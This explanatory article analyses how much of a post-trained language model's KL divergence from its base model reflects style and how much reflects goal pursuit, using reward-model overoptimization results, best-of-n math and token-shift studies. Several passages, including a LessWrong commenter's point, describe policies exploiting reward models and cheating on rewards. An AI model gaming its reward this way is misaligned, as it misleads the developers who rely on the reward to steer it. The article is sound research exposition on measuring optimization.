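# How much of a trained language model's divergence from its reference model is style, and how much is goal pursuit

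## What is a reference model, and why is distance from it read as optimization?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of one) that could come next. To generate a response, software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses to any prompt. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes language models this way and calls this distribution a policy, the term used in reinforcement learning.

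Developers first train a base model only to predict text, using a very large collection of it. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, because its training text contains both patterns. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests.

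Real pipelines combine these methods. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a language model trained first with SFT on chat, reasoning and coding examples, then with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and code with right-or-wrong rewards, and then with more reinforcement learning on long software and search tasks. The next stage was a general round that explicitly targeted tone, along with correctness and quality on particular tasks. The developers mixed answers by human experts into this round because training on model-written text alone drifts toward patterns that are "often verbose, formulaic, or lacking the nuance of skilled human writing". In the last stage, they trained the model to match its own earlier checkpoints, which recovered skills that later stages had eroded.

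A reference model is the version of a model used as the baseline for a comparison. In RLHF it is often the SFT model, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The choice of reference changes the measured divergence considerably, because divergence from the base model includes everything the policy learned by imitation during SFT, such as what a chat answer looks like, and divergence from the SFT model does not. From here on, "reference" alone means the base model.

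### One number for the distance

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the reference, x for the prompt and y for a response. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ].

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A response ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference contributes log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The KL is the average of these contributions over the responses the policy produces. The KL is zero only when the two distributions agree.

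KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. Suppose the reference π₀ answers a prompt with A half the time and B half the time, while the policy π always answers A. Then KL(π ‖ π₀) is log 2, about 0.69 nats, because the policy has doubled the probability of the one response it gives. KL(π₀ ‖ π) is infinite, because it averages over the reference's responses, and the policy never gives half of them. Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the policy-first direction, which practitioners call the reverse KL, grows large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference puts little. Responses that the policy has dropped affect the reverse KL only indirectly, through the extra probability on those that remain.

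Entropy is a related quantity that involves a single distribution. It measures how spread out the policy's responses are, and it is the average of −log π(y | x) over those responses. Entropy is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and log 8, about 2.08 nats, for one that picks evenly among eight.

Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens:

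log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] = Σₜ [ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) ].

This is also how engineers estimate the divergence. They have the policy write a response, run both models over the text, subtract the reference's log-probability from the policy's at each token, and add up the differences. The difference can be negative for a single token, but its average over the policy's own choices at each position cannot, so small differences add up with length. For example, if the policy exceeds the reference by a hypothetical but modest 0.2 nats per token, making a typical token 1.22 times as likely as before, a 500-token response accumulates 100 nats.

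### Optimization in bits

Distance from a reference model is read as optimization partly because of an older idea from outside machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed in *Optimization* (2008), and again a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), to measure a process by how small a target it hits. He ranks all possible outcomes by some preference ordering and finds the share that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The negative base-2 logarithm of that share is the optimization power in bits. Twenty bits means hitting a target of about one in a million.

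Yudkowsky's measure needs a baseline, since "share of all outcomes" means little until someone fixes how likely each outcome was to begin with. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later post that reviews such proposals, the baseline is an explicit default distribution, and the measure becomes

optimization power = −log₂ (default probability of doing at least as well).

If eight possible outcomes are equally likely by default, achieving the second best counts as 2 bits of optimization, because two of the eight are at least that good. If a policy's outcomes vary, we average the number of bits over them.

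A commenter on that post objected that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem. The commenter's example was that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the measure reflects this difference only if the baseline already includes it. This seems right for the physical world. Language models are an easier case because the base model is itself a distribution, and anyone with access to it can draw samples and count. If the base model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, a correct solution counts as 3 bits of optimization. The number still depends on the baseline, so the same solution counts as only 1 bit against an SFT model that solves the problem half the time.

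The preference ordering matters as much as the baseline. Yudkowsky gave the example of 30 coin flips that land in some random-looking sequence. That exact sequence had a chance of about one in a billion, so anyone who declared afterwards that it was the desired one could credit the coin with 30 bits of optimization. His answer was that a preference is worth attributing to something only if it helps compress or predict further observations. An outcome therefore counts as optimization only if it is both rare and high on an ordering that someone had grounds to state.

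### KL as a budget

The second idea grew out of engineering practice. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy trained hard against it will come to exploit its errors. Developers of RLHF systems therefore subtract a penalty and maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ reference),

where β sets the price of a nat. The objective comes from optimal control, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces its use on language models to work by Ziegler and others in 2019. That early work treated the divergence as a budget in a fairly literal sense. As Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10*, the researchers picked a target KL and let a feedback controller raise β when the policy had moved too far and lower it when the policy had moved too little, so that runs with different random seeds ended at about the same divergence.

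*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to the penalized objective. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results so they sum to one. Two responses with equal reward therefore keep the same relative odds as in the reference. At this optimum, the policy has moved only where the reward pushed it, so every nat of divergence contributes to higher reward. A network trained for a finite number of steps with shared weights is not guaranteed to reach this optimum.

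In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how reward changes as a model's KL from its starting policy grows. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its output the gold score. They trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on its judgements and optimized language models against these proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As the KL grew, the gold score rose at first and could later fall, even as the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL, the gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β (not the penalty weight above) are constants fitted to each setting. They chose the best-of-n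 formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later extended the data to n = 60,000.

Results this regular explain much of why researchers read distance from the reference model as optimization. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from the same year, Hilton and Gao wrote that the KL divergence "measures how much optimization we have done". In the settings they had studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of around 10 nats before the true objective began to decline.

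But Gao and colleagues also concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for both optimization and overoptimization. A policy can shift in directions "orthogonal to the reward signal", which raises the KL without changing the proxy or gold score. A small, well-aimed shift can also change behaviour substantially while adding little KL. Their starting policies were SFT models, so their KL measurements exclude any divergence between an SFT model and its base.

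Developers have since moved away from the budget, at least for some kinds of training. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026, usually with a small fixed β instead of a controller. Many RLVR recipes have no penalty. The GLM-5 developers removed it from their reasoning stage to speed up learning, and Moonshot's recipes for its Kimi models use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert and coworkers tried a small penalty when training an agent for command-line work, but dropped it because it lowered the reward, even though it made collapses less severe. RLVR recipes may omit the penalty partly because automatic checks are harder to exploit than learned reward models, so there is less exploitation to prevent.

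Without a KL penalty, the objective does not penalize changes that earn no reward, so the argument from the exact solution no longer applies. Lambert shows the log of one such run, which applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model of OLMo 2 7B with β at zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbs while the KL rises and then fluctuates. This is a single run, and Lambert calls the shape healthy, but the two curves clearly do not have to move together. Other recipes keep the penalty and periodically reset the reference to a recent version of the policy, a practice for which Huang and colleagues prove favourable convergence results. A model trained this way can stay close to its current reference throughout and still finish far from the base model.

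### Where the two ideas meet

KL and Yudkowsky's measure give the same value if responses are drawn from the reference until one falls inside some set S, and only that one is kept. This makes each response in S more probable by the same factor, one over the reference probability of S, so the KL is −log of the reference probability of S. If S is the set of correct answers and the reference is correct one time in eight, the KL is log 8, which is 2.08 nats or 3 bits. Yudkowsky's measure also gives 3 bits for a correct answer.

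Best-of-n sampling comes close to this. Give each possible response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference's responses that score below it. Under the reference, u is spread evenly. The highest of n independent draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its divergence from the reference is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u for the winner is −1/n. Hence

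KL(best of n ‖ reference) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100, this is 4.605 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats, or 5.2 bits. Keeping only the top 2.7 per cent of the reference's outputs would produce the same divergence.

Yudkowsky's measure for the same procedure also has a simple form. The average of −log(share of reference responses at least as good as the winner) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which for n = 100 is 5.19 nats, or 7.5 bits. The two grow in step:

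| n | KL, nats | KL, bits | Yudkowsky's measure, average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.4 | 16.7 |

The gap settles at a little over two bits. It exists because Yudkowsky's measure scores each winner by its own rank, and most winners of a best-of-100 draw rank well inside that top 2.7 per cent.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which researchers had quoted for years as an equality, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which earns the reward. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit and already gives 3.62 nats at n = 100. The formula is accurate when every response is rare, so that n draws almost never repeat one. The paper's bound on the error for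 n = 100 is 19,800 times the probability of the most likely response, which is negligible for a long essay but useless for a yes-or-no question. The link between KL and selection still holds. In the two-output case, the reference does at least as well as the winner half the time, so Yudkowsky's measure gives 1 bit, and the true KL approaches 1 bit too.

KL tracks selection here because best-of-n changes the reference distribution only through the ranking, so a response becomes more or less probable strictly according to its score. If the winners have more bullet points than the average sample, that is because bullet points, or something that goes with them, raised the score.

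### From large KL to strong pursuit

Reading a trained model's divergence as a sign of how hard it optimizes assumes that this result also holds for training that changes a network's weights. The 500-token answer with 100 nats of divergence shows how strong that assumption is. By the best-of-n formula, 100 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 10⁴⁴ samples. Post-training might select that hard, but it seems much more likely that a large part of the divergence came from something else.

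Direct evidence shows that models can perform a task equally well but differ in their distance from the base model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) compared SFT and reinforcement learning at similar performance on a new task. They found that reinforcement learning tends toward solutions with little KL divergence from the base model, whereas SFT can end arbitrarily far away. They use this distance to predict how much the model forgets, which is different from how well it pursues the task.

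A common worry in AI safety is that a powerful optimizer will find solutions that score well but that nobody wanted. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks how far staying close to a base model protects against this. It notes that training methods limit change in the distribution over actions, while we would like to limit change in the distribution over outcomes. One commenter also doubted the protection, arguing that a KL penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and that a model can still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that end in blatant cheating on the reward.

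That worry is about small divergences that may hide strong pursuit of a goal. The inference under test starts instead from a large KL divergence between a trained model and its base model. The first step is that the base model would rarely have produced the trained model's responses, which follows from the definition of KL divergence. The second is that the trained model is therefore hitting a small target, and the third is that it is therefore pursuing some goal strongly. The second step requires an ordering of outcomes in which the responses rank high, which KL divergence does not provide.

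## Why can a model be far from its reference without aiming at anything?

KL divergence compares the probabilities two models assign to complete texts, so a new greeting raises it in the same way as a new final answer. A goal usually concerns much less of the text. Someone who wants a mathematics problem solved may care only whether the answer is right. We can find out how much of the divergence such a goal could account for by grouping responses by outcome, which in this case is whether the answer is right.

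### Splitting the divergence by outcome

Take any outcome o that someone can compute from the response, such as "correct" or "incorrect". Write π(o) for the total probability that the policy gives to responses with outcome o, and π(y | o) for the probability of response y among those responses. (The prompt is the same throughout, so the formulas leave it out.) The probability of a response is then π(o) × π(y | o), and the same holds for the reference. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

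log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ] = log [ π(o) / π₀(o) ] + log [ π(y | o) / π₀(y | o) ].

The KL is the average of the left side over the policy's responses, so averaging the right side the same way gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(policy's outcomes ‖ reference's outcomes) + Σₒ π(o) × KL( π(· | o) ‖ π₀(· | o) ).

The first term is the outcome divergence. The second is the same-outcome divergence, which adds the divergence among correct responses to the divergence among incorrect ones, each weighted by how often the policy produces that kind of response. This decomposition is the chain rule for KL divergence, a textbook identity also used outside language modelling. *On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets* (2020) uses it in a proof about control systems. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies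 it to correct and incorrect responses, as here.

If the reference is correct with probability q and the policy with probability z, the outcome divergence is

z log(z / q) + (1 − z) log( (1 − z) / (1 − q) ).

Neither term of the split can be negative, so the divergence between the two models' outcomes is never larger than the KL divergence between their responses. This is the data-processing inequality. Reducing two distributions to some feature of them cannot make them easier to tell apart. The inequality also covers outcomes that depend partly on chance, such as whether a reader accepts the advice in a response, as long as the same response has the same chance of each outcome whichever model wrote it.

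The outcome divergence also has a maximum, which is the negative log of the reference's probability for its rarest outcome. If the reference solves a problem one time in eight, correctness can account for at most log 8, or 2.08 nats. If the 500-token response with 100 nats of divergence was an answer to such a problem, at least 97.9 of those nats come from how the policy distributes probability among responses with the same outcome, however good the policy has become.

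### The cheapest way to change an outcome

The outcome divergence is also the smallest KL with which any policy could reach the same outcome probabilities. Once those probabilities are fixed, so is the first term, and the best a policy can do is bring the second term to zero. It does so by keeping the reference's relative odds among responses that share an outcome:

π(y) = π₀(y) × π(o) / π₀(o).

In words, the policy multiplies the probability of every correct response by one factor and that of every incorrect response by another.

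Philosophers know this formula as Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey, who proposed it for revising beliefs on uncertain evidence. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, illustrate it with four suspects in a theft, each initially 25 per cent likely to be guilty. Evidence then makes it 80 per cent likely that the thief is left-handed. If two of the suspects are left-handed, their probabilities rise to 40 per cent each and the other two fall to 10 per cent each. The evidence does not distinguish between the two left-handed suspects, so they remain equally likely to be guilty. Diaconis and Zabell show that this distribution alone has the lowest KL from the starting distribution among all those with the required group probabilities.

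For a policy that is always correct, the rule is to delete the reference's wrong answers and rescale the probabilities of the rest. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) use this filtered distribution as the ideal target for training on checkable problems, because it is the always-correct distribution closest to the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for rejection sampling, which draws from a model until an answer passes the check.

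With a KL penalty, reward training for correctness follows the same rule but doesn't completely remove wrong answers. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) also interpret its exact solution as a belief revision, with the reference as the prior and exp(reward / β) as the evidence. If the reward depends only on the outcome, so does the evidence, and the optimum has no same-outcome divergence. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, training multiplies the odds of being correct by exp(1/β). Increasing accuracy from 50 to 95 per cent raises those odds from 1 to 19, which requires a β of about 0.34. Wrong answers disappear only as β approaches zero, where Kruszewski and colleagues show that the optimum becomes the filtered distribution.

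### Rare outcomes require a large KL, but a large KL does not require rare outcomes

Suppose the reference reaches some outcome with probability p, and the policy reaches it with probability z. Expanding the outcome divergence and dropping a term that is never negative leaves z log(1/p) minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event, which is at most log 2. Hence

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≥ z log(1/p) − log 2.

Suppose an outcome has probability p of one in a million under the reference, and a policy reaches it with probability z of 90 per cent. By the exact formula, the policy's KL from the reference must be at least 12.1 nats, however it was trained. If the outcome is the preferred one, z log(1/p) is Yudkowsky's measure of optimization strength, averaged over the policy's responses. For goals with two outcomes, this average can exceed the KL by at most one bit.

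A measured KL therefore limits how often the policy can reach an outcome that is rare under the reference. If the KL is 1 nat, the policy reaches an outcome that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference at most about 9.5 per cent of the time. This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, since 9.5 per cent is still almost a hundred thousand times the reference's rate.

The inequality gives no bound in the other direction. If the reference solves a problem half the time, the filtered policy is always correct at a KL of 0.69 nats. A policy that always gives one particular correct answer, word for word, is also always correct, but if the reference writes that answer with probability 10⁻²⁰, the policy's KL is 46 nats. A reward for correctness alone favours neither policy, because every correct answer gets the same top score and, as Korbak and colleagues point out, plain reward maximization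 requires only that all probability go to the highest-scoring responses. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that RLVR in practice tends to concentrate on a narrow part of the correct answers, which would put real policies somewhere between these two.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network to label images of handwritten digits, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd one. The network could therefore be perfectly accurate however it divided its probability among the five acceptable labels. SFT trained it to imitate labels from one arbitrary correct distribution, while reinforcement learning rewarded it for getting the parity right. SFT ended further from the starting model at comparable accuracy. But when the researchers calculated the perfectly accurate label distribution with the lowest KL from the starting model and used it for SFT, the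 network forgot less of an earlier task than it did with reinforcement learning. The extra distance seems to have come from the choice of labels rather than from SFT itself.

A second experiment, in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization*, comes closer to measuring the two terms separately. It uses an artificial problem with 200 possible actions, 12 of them correct for any given input, and a small network that starts with roughly 10 per cent of its probability on the correct ones. The researchers trained the network with several different penalties, and with none, and compared runs that ended near 96 per cent correct. By the formula above, the outcome divergence is about 2.05 nats in every run. The divergence among the correct actions varied considerably and was by far the lowest with the paper's proposed penalty, which targets exactly that quantity. The researchers averaged this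 divergence over the reference's actions, so their figures do not add to the 2.05 nats. The ordinary KL penalty did worse, although its exact optimum would have kept the correct actions' relative odds. Presumably a network with shared weights did not reach that optimum in 1,000 training steps.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy differs from its reference in only two ways. It answers a certain question correctly 95 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent. It also begins every response with a stock phrase that the reference writes with probability e⁻¹², or about six times in a million. The phrase is unrelated to correctness, so the reference is right half the time whether or not it uses the phrase.

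The outcome divergence is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.5), which is 0.610 − 0.115, or 0.49 nats. The second term is the weighted average of the divergences within the correct and the incorrect responses. All of the policy's correct responses begin with the phrase, but only a fraction e⁻¹² of the reference's do. The policy therefore makes each such response e¹² times as likely within the group, which gives a divergence of 12 nats. The incorrect responses also give 12 nats, so the average is 12. The table compares this policy with two others that each make only one of the changes.

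| Policy | Correct | Outcome divergence | Same-outcome divergence | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, no phrase | 95% | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Phrase only | 50% | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Both | 95% | 0.49 | 12 | 12.49 |

About 96 per cent of the total divergence is style. The policy with only the phrase is the clearest example of a model that is far from its reference without aiming at anything. It solves no more problems than before, yet it is 12 nats from its reference, which is about the minimum divergence needed to make an outcome that is one in a million under the reference happen 90 per cent of the time.

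Treating all 12.49 nats as selection would greatly overstate how strongly the policy selects for correct answers. By the best-of-n formula, 12.49 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 725,000 samples. But anyone with an answer checker could match the policy's accuracy by drawing four or five samples from the reference, since at least one of four is correct 93.75 per cent of the time, and at least one of five 96.9 per cent. Yudkowsky's measure gives 1 bit for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so the policy averages 0.95 bits, compared with a KL of 18 bits.

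The example involves a single question. Suppose instead that 50 and 95 per cent were average accuracies over a benchmark. The reference might solve half the questions 99.9 per cent of the time and the other half 0.1 per cent of the time, while the policy solves the first half every time and the second half 90 per cent of the time. The outcome divergence would then be almost zero on the easy questions and 5.89 nats on the hard ones. The mean would be 2.95 nats, six times the earlier figure, and the stock phrase would make up 80 per cent of the total divergence instead of 96. Pooled accuracy can understate the outcome divergence but never overstate it, so the divergence has to be calculated separately for each question.

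### The share of style depends on the stated outcome

The mathematics gives no reason to choose correctness as the outcome. If a bank wanted every response to open with a legal notice, and the stock phrase were that notice, the same policy would have 12 nats of outcome divergence and 0.49 nats of other divergence. If the bank wanted responses to be correct and include the notice, all 12.49 nats would be outcome divergence. The share of the divergence that counts as "style" is therefore 96 per cent if the goal is correctness, 4 per cent if it is the notice, and 0 per cent if it is both.

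Adding detail to the outcome never lowers the outcome divergence, and enough detail makes it equal the entire KL. Diaconis and Zabell describe the coarsest grouping that does this, which puts two responses together whenever the policy has changed their probabilities by the same factor. Within each group, the two models give the responses the same relative odds, so the same-outcome divergence is zero. If this grouping is called a goal, the goal is just "whatever this policy does more often than its reference". Someone in Yudkowsky's coin-flip example makes the same mistake by declaring the target after seeing the sequence. A split is informative only if whoever named the outcome had grounds for it before looking at how the policy had changed.

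### When style and correctness go together

The stock phrase was easy to separate because it was independent of correctness, but real features often are not. Diaconis and Zabell prove that reweighting by one grouping is guaranteed to leave the probabilities of another unchanged only if the two were independent beforehand. In their theft example, suppose one left-handed suspect and one right-handed suspect are women. The probability that the thief is a woman then stays at 50 per cent after the evidence about handedness. If both left-handers were women and both right-handers men, it would rise to 80 per cent, even though none of the evidence was about sex.

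Step-by-step working could plausibly be connected with correctness. In an invented example, the reference writes out its steps in 10 per cent of responses. It is correct in 90 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the rest, or 45 per cent overall. Selecting only for correct answers, until 90 per cent are correct, would raise the share of responses with written steps from 10 to about 18 per cent. The policy would then look different from its reference, even though its same-outcome divergence would be zero.

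Now take a policy that always writes out its steps and is otherwise identical to the reference. Its accuracy is 90 per cent, and its KL is log 10, or 2.30 nats. The chain rule allows us to split this total in either order:

- Splitting by correctness first gives 0.45 nats of outcome divergence and 1.85 nats among responses with the same outcome.
- Splitting by format first gives 2.30 nats for the format and nothing for correctness, because the policy is exactly as accurate as the reference among responses with written steps.

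Both calculations are right, but the second could lead readers to conclude that the policy differs from its reference only in style, even though its accuracy has doubled. The format here is a means of getting the answer right. The 1.85 nats are the extra divergence from reaching 90 per cent accuracy by this route instead of the one that diverges least, since the policy now writes out its steps even where a bare answer would have been correct. They are not style in the sense of features that someone could change without affecting the outcome. Same-outcome divergence is therefore only an upper limit on style, and some of it may help the policy get answers right.

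To tell whether a feature is a means to an outcome or just style, one has to change the feature and see whether the outcome changes. This is simple for an opening phrase. Each token depends only on the text before it, so inserting the phrase and letting the reference continue gives exactly the responses it would have given if it had generated the phrase itself. If its accuracy on that prompt stays at 50 per cent, the phrase is style. Comparing responses that happen to contain the phrase with those that don't, across a whole benchmark, is less reliable because the reference may use the phrase mostly on easy questions. Features of the whole response, such as layout or length, are harder to test because changing them means replacing text throughout, which may also alter the reasoning.

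## How much comes from formatting, stock openings and refusal templates?

Several research groups have compared chat models with their base models one token at a time. At most positions, both models favour the same token. Where they differ, the chat model's choice is often a greeting, a connecting word, the start of a list or a disclaimer. The number of nats these words account for is harder to estimate, because the best-known studies count positions rather than measure nats, and some of the words change the answer.

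The comparisons grew out of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a language model acquires almost all its knowledge and ability during pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. They supported it indirectly, by showing that supervised fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples was enough to produce a good assistant. Later in 2023, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues looked for direct evidence in the models' token probabilities in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*.

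### Comparing the models token by token

Lin and colleagues had a chat model answer 1,000 prompts by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. At every position, they gave the base model the prompt and the chat model's answer so far, and recorded how the base model ranked the chat model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

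For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, 77.7 per cent of the chat model's tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2 per cent were in its top three. Tokens outside the top three count as shifted. Across three pairs of base and chat models of this size, two of them with chat models trained by SFT alone, the reported share of shifted tokens was 5 to 7 per cent, slightly below the 7.8 per cent implied by the Llama 2 average. "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To" were often shifted in all three pairs. Other shifted tokens began polite openings such as "Thank you", apologies, or a closing reminder that starts with "Remember". Tokens carrying factual content were mostly unshifted. In one example, the answer "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were all the base model's first choices.

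The KL divergence also fell as the response went on, and near the end the base model gave the chat model's tokens probabilities close to 1. This is partly because the base model predicts each token from everything the chat model has written so far. An opening such as "Thank you for asking!" adds to the divergence, but after it the base model also predicts a polite and helpful answer, so the text that follows from the opening adds little.

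Some of the early divergence arises because the trained model answers the question, while a base model given a bare question may not. If the stated goal is to get the question answered, this part of the divergence is a change of outcome. Its size depends on how the researcher formats the prompt for the base model.

### Why a page full of formatting can add few nats

Lists work the same way as openings. Suppose a base model would start a numbered list 5 per cent of the time where a chat model always does. The first item then adds log 20, or 3.0 nats, to the divergence. If the base model continues the list with 95 per cent probability at each step once it has begun, nine more items add only 0.05 nats each. The whole ten-item list adds about 3.5 nats, most of it from the first item.

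This makes it hard to convert counts of formatting habits into divergence. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) proposes an amplification ratio for features such as punctuation, discourse markers and structural elements. The ratio is a feature's frequency per 1,000 words in a model's output divided by its frequency in human-written text. A ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as people do. The paper's hypothesis is that most such features fall outside a tolerance band around 1. The ratio describes a model's habits well, but it counts the tenth list item the same as the first. It also uses human text as its baseline, which can differ from what a base model would write after a particular prompt.

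Post-training can also remove markup. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 2's base model answers a word problem under Markdown headings for the solution, an explanation and hints. The chat model drops the headings, opens with "To find the total cost" and numbers its steps. These changes all add to the divergence.

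### Positions are not nats

A count of shifted positions can be zero even when the divergence is large. Suppose a base model gives its first choice 80 per cent probability at each of 500 positions, and a policy always picks that first choice. No position is shifted, because the two models have the same top token throughout, but each position adds log(1/0.8), or 0.223 nats, so the KL is about 112 nats. Greedy decoding hides this difference because it uses only the top token, whereas KL compares the models' sampling probabilities.

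The count can also understate how much the shifted tokens matter. A token with 1 per cent probability under the base model and 90 per cent under the chat model adds 4.5 nats, so 30 such tokens in a 500-token response, or 6 per cent of positions, add 135 nats. Their share of the total depends on the other 470 positions. If the chat model is nearly certain of its token at each of those, the 30 shifted positions make up about 85 per cent of the divergence when the base model gives the other tokens 95 per cent probability, and about 56 per cent when it gives them 80 per cent. Lin and colleagues' position counts are compatible with either figure.

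Filler words may also account for much of the raw KL. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared models' predictions for the first token of an answer before and after SFT on factual questions. The base model put much of its probability on words such as "the" and "a", which training made less likely. The researchers expected these words to distort the KL, so they kept only the fine-tuned model's ten most likely tokens and rescaled both distributions before comparing them. Without this correction, the KL at that position would have reflected changes in phrasing as well as changes in what the model knew.

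### A prompt as a control for style

If post-training mainly teaches style, a prompt that demonstrates the style should make a base model behave much like a chat model. Lin and colleagues tested this with a method they call URIAL, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and places a system prompt and as few as three fixed example answers before the user's question. They rewrote the examples in the style of a chat assistant. Each one affirms the question, gives some background, lists items or steps in detail, and ends with a summary that includes a safety reminder.

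On 1,000 instructions from nine datasets, the prompted base models closed much of the gap to the chat models. The strongest matched or surpassed Mistral-7b-Instruct, which was trained with SFT, and Llama-2-70b-chat, which was trained with SFT and RLHF. The evaluation scored responses on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. Scores for clarity and engagement partly depend on style, so a prompted model could score well overall without knowing or solving as much as the chat model.

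The same kind of prompt can serve as a control when measuring divergence. The idea is to compute the policy's KL twice, first from the plain base model and then from the base model with the style prompt s in front of the question. The difference is

KL(π ‖ π₀) − KL(π ‖ π₀ with s) = the average, over the policy's responses, of log [ π₀(y | s, x) / π₀(y | x) ].

This is the number of nats by which the prompt lowers the base model's average surprisal on the policy's responses. In the earlier example, a stock phrase contributed 12 of the 12.49 nats. If a style prompt raised the base model's probability of that phrase from e⁻¹² to e⁻² without changing its accuracy, the KL would fall to 2.49 nats. The control would attribute 10 nats to style and miss the other 2 that come from the phrase.

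The control can err in both directions. It leaves some style in the remainder, because three examples cannot convey every habit of a particular chat model, and a prompt that demonstrates the wrong habits could even increase the KL. It can also count too much as style if the prompt changes outcomes. We can check for this second error by testing the prompted base model on the outcome in question, and Chen and colleagues report such tests for URIAL on Llama 2:

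| Model | Maths problems solved | Harmful answers | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| 7B base with style prompt | 4.9% | 7% | 41% |
| 7B base with retrained final layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 80% | 23% |
| 13B base with style prompt | 17.7% | 5% | 50% |
| 13B base with retrained final layer | 22.6% | 0% | 55% |
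| 13B chat | 32.4% | 0% | 71% |

On the 7B model, the prompt had little effect on mathematics, so it would be a fairly clean control for style on that task. On the 13B model, the prompt produced 43 per cent of the chat model's gain. It also removed most harmful answers at both sizes, so subtracting its effect from a KL divergence measured on harmful requests would count much of the change in refusals as style.

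### Small words that change the answer

The rows with a retrained final layer come from Chen and colleagues' attempt to separate superficial from deep changes. A language model's final layer turns its internal representation of the text into scores for each possible next token. They froze the rest of the base model and trained only this layer to imitate the chat model's token probabilities. They argue that anything the base model gained this way is restyling, because the layers that relate tokens to one another did not change.

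The new layer brought the KL from the chat model close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens of a response, where the original divergence was greatest, but a gap remained later in the response. The layer eliminated harmful and toxic answers and recovered, on average, 58 per cent of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78 per cent of its gain in truthfulness. Chen and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is right about a large part of post-training but wrong about reasoning and the use of context.

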